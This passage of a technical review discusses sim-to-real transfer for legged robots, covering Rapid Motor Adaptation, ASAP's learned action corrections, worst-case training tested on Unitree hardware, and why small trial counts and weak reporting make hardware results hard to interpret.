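1. Train a walking policy that receives the true physics of each simulated world. The simulator supplies 17 numbers, such as friction, payload and motor strength, and a network compresses them to 8.
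2. Train a second network to estimate those 8 numbers from the robot's last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second.

On the real robot, the second network's estimates replace the true values. The method works because the same command moves the robot differently on ice than on concrete, and the difference shows in the recent history. The estimates don't have to be physically correct, because the robot doesn't need to distinguish a heavy load from a weak motor if both require the same action.

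This is the learning agent of the theory, with the trial and error done in advance. It still depends on the dynamics staying the same for a while. In training, the physics changed with a probability of 0.004, presumably at each step. That would be once every 250 steps on average, five times the length of the history the network uses.

The researchers ran the policy on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, without further training. It crossed sand, mud, tall grass and hiking trails without a failure, walked down stairs on a trail in 70% of trials, and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80%. The simulator had no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. These rates are for the complete system, so on their own they don't show how much the adaptation contributed.

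One weakness is that the walking policy trains with correct values but runs on estimates. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds a third phase, in which the policy trains again using the imperfect estimates. The researchers then tested the two-legged robot Cassie on foam, slippery ground and rough terrain, and had it tow a load.

Training on too wide a range of physics can make even an adaptive policy overly conservative. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) compares five methods for legged robots, including RMA, by training in one simulator and testing in another over 100 ten-second commands. RMA still tended to be conservative when the training physics varied widely. The paper's own method adapts the policy inside a dynamics model learned from data, and the researchers ran the adapted policy on a real robot carrying 15 kg.

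### Correcting the simulator

Randomising over a wider range of masses may not help if the simulator's equations for the motors are wrong. He and Xu describe a 2018 study in which Tan and colleagues could not get a four-legged robot walking with randomised dynamics alone and first had to improve the model of its motors. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers varied friction, link mass and centre of mass across 4,096 parallel simulations and pushed the simulated robot at random, but their policy still had significant trouble on the real robot until they added a motor model learned from data.

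*ASAP* (2025) presents a more general correction and tests it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 23 controlled joints. The researchers first train a policy in an ordinary simulator and record its movements on the real robot. They then replay the recorded actions in the simulator, where the robot drifts away from the recorded path, and train a network $\Delta$ to adjust each action so that the simulated robot stays on it. The corrected simulator is

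$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t+\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

If the simulated motors are too strong, for instance, $\Delta$ weakens the commands. The policy trains further in this corrected simulation and then runs on the robot without $\Delta$. Adjusting actions can only imitate errors that some other action would have produced, so it cannot make a rigid simulated leg bend. Training against altered actions has the same limit.

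Real data was hard to collect. The fast movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke while the researchers were recording. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, so they corrected only the four ankle joints, which took 100 clips.

The hardware test compared the policy before and after this correction on two movements. The average error in body position fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball celebration that was absent from the correction data. The corrected policy had also trained for longer, which could explain some of the gain. The test did not include a policy with the same extra training in the uncorrected simulator.

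The researchers made a fairer comparison only between simulators, using a second simulator in place of reality. They compared ASAP with ordinary system identification, which adjusts the simulator's masses and motor gains to fit the data, and with a network that corrects the next state directly. On the hardest movements, ASAP's error was 129 mm, while every alternative's error was at least 175 mm.

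The ASAP paper also tested whether random noise could do the same job as the learned correction. Further training with random disturbances to the actions helped, but left an error of 150 mm, compared with 126 mm for ASAP. (A caption in the same paper gives 173 mm for the noise.) The learned corrections were largest at the ankles and knees and differed between left and right, a pattern that noise of equal strength at every joint cannot reproduce. This is some of the most direct evidence that a wrong model and noise are different problems for a trained network too, although the test used another simulator in place of a real robot.

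A correction learned from one robot's recordings is specific to that robot. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) raises this objection after fitting ASAP's correction on different hardware, and offers a method that needs no such recordings. A correction is attractive for the factory if the new arm will stay in service for years, but much less so if the factory swaps arms every month.

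Correction and randomisation can also be combined. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first, then randomising only what remains uncertain, so that the policy does not become over-cautious.

### Has anyone tested worst-case training on a robot?

Training for the worst case has helped on a real robot, but the results are modest. Zhang and colleagues, who widen the uncertainty set for the parameters that matter most, trained policies in simulation to make an A1 robot stand and walk, then ran each policy 50 times on the real robot. The ordinary policy failed to stand, while the worst-case policy stood about as well as it had in simulation.

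Walking was harder. The ordinary policy barely moved the robot's legs. The worst-case policy bent and moved all of them and reached a higher speed. It still did much worse than in simulation, and a policy trained by domain randomisation walked better than either.

That comparison favoured domain randomisation, whose simulators covered masses from 10 to 14 kg, motor strengths from 80% to 120% of nominal and sensor delays of up to 40 ms, the same ranges that the researchers list for the real robot. The worst-case policy was trained on a single 12 kg robot with no delay. At the robot's 33 control steps per second, a 40 ms delay is longer than one step, so the worst-case policy may have been acting on outdated readings, which it had never received in training. The result shows that knowing which errors to expect is valuable, but not that averaging over a set of models beats planning for the worst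 one when both methods have the same set.

In the second test, the hardware part of Chen and colleagues' work on smooth critics, a Unitree Go2 trotted at three speeds with an extra 2 or 4 kg on board. Compared with ordinary PPO, the worst-case policy changed its actions less abruptly in all six conditions, but followed the commanded speed more closely in only three. Its average speed error across the six was 0.42 m/s, against 0.44 m/s for PPO. That difference is too small to matter much, and the speeds were estimated from the robot's own sensors. Smoother movements may reduce strain on the motors, but they aren't evidence that the robot copes better with the load.

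Robust options have been tested in simulation, but neither Mankowitz and colleagues nor Hiraoka and colleagues report a hardware test in the papers that introduced their methods. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but the simulated results don't show whether robust options would help the factory's real arm.

### Why hardware results are hard to interpret

When a simulated robot falls, the experimenter can restore one parameter at a time until it stays up, but cannot do this with a real robot's friction. Zhang and colleagues attribute their walking results to noisy and delayed estimates of position and speed as well as to wrong parameters, and their experiment cannot separate these causes. Peng and colleagues came closer to separating them by changing the training instead of the robot, but their results show only which kinds of training the policy needed. Training with sensor noise might also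 have made the policy smoother, and so better able to handle a wrong mass.

Small numbers of trials are a further problem. If one method really succeeds 80% of the time and another 90%, an experimenter needs about 200 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The puck experiments used between 10 and 28 trials.

Reporting is often worse than that. He and Xu graded 43 claims about transfer from simulation to reality. In 34, the comparison isolated what was being transferred, but only three of those also gave a measure of spread and the number of trials or training runs. They found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims they graded, which included other kinds of transfer. They chose the papers themselves and one person did the main grading, so these figures may not hold for the whole field.

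The range of machines is also narrow: RMA, ASAP and both tests of worst-case training used robots from one manufacturer, Unitree. Researchers have little reason to write up a policy that failed outside the simulator, so the published success rates are probably higher than an engineer should expect when trying these methods on a new machine.
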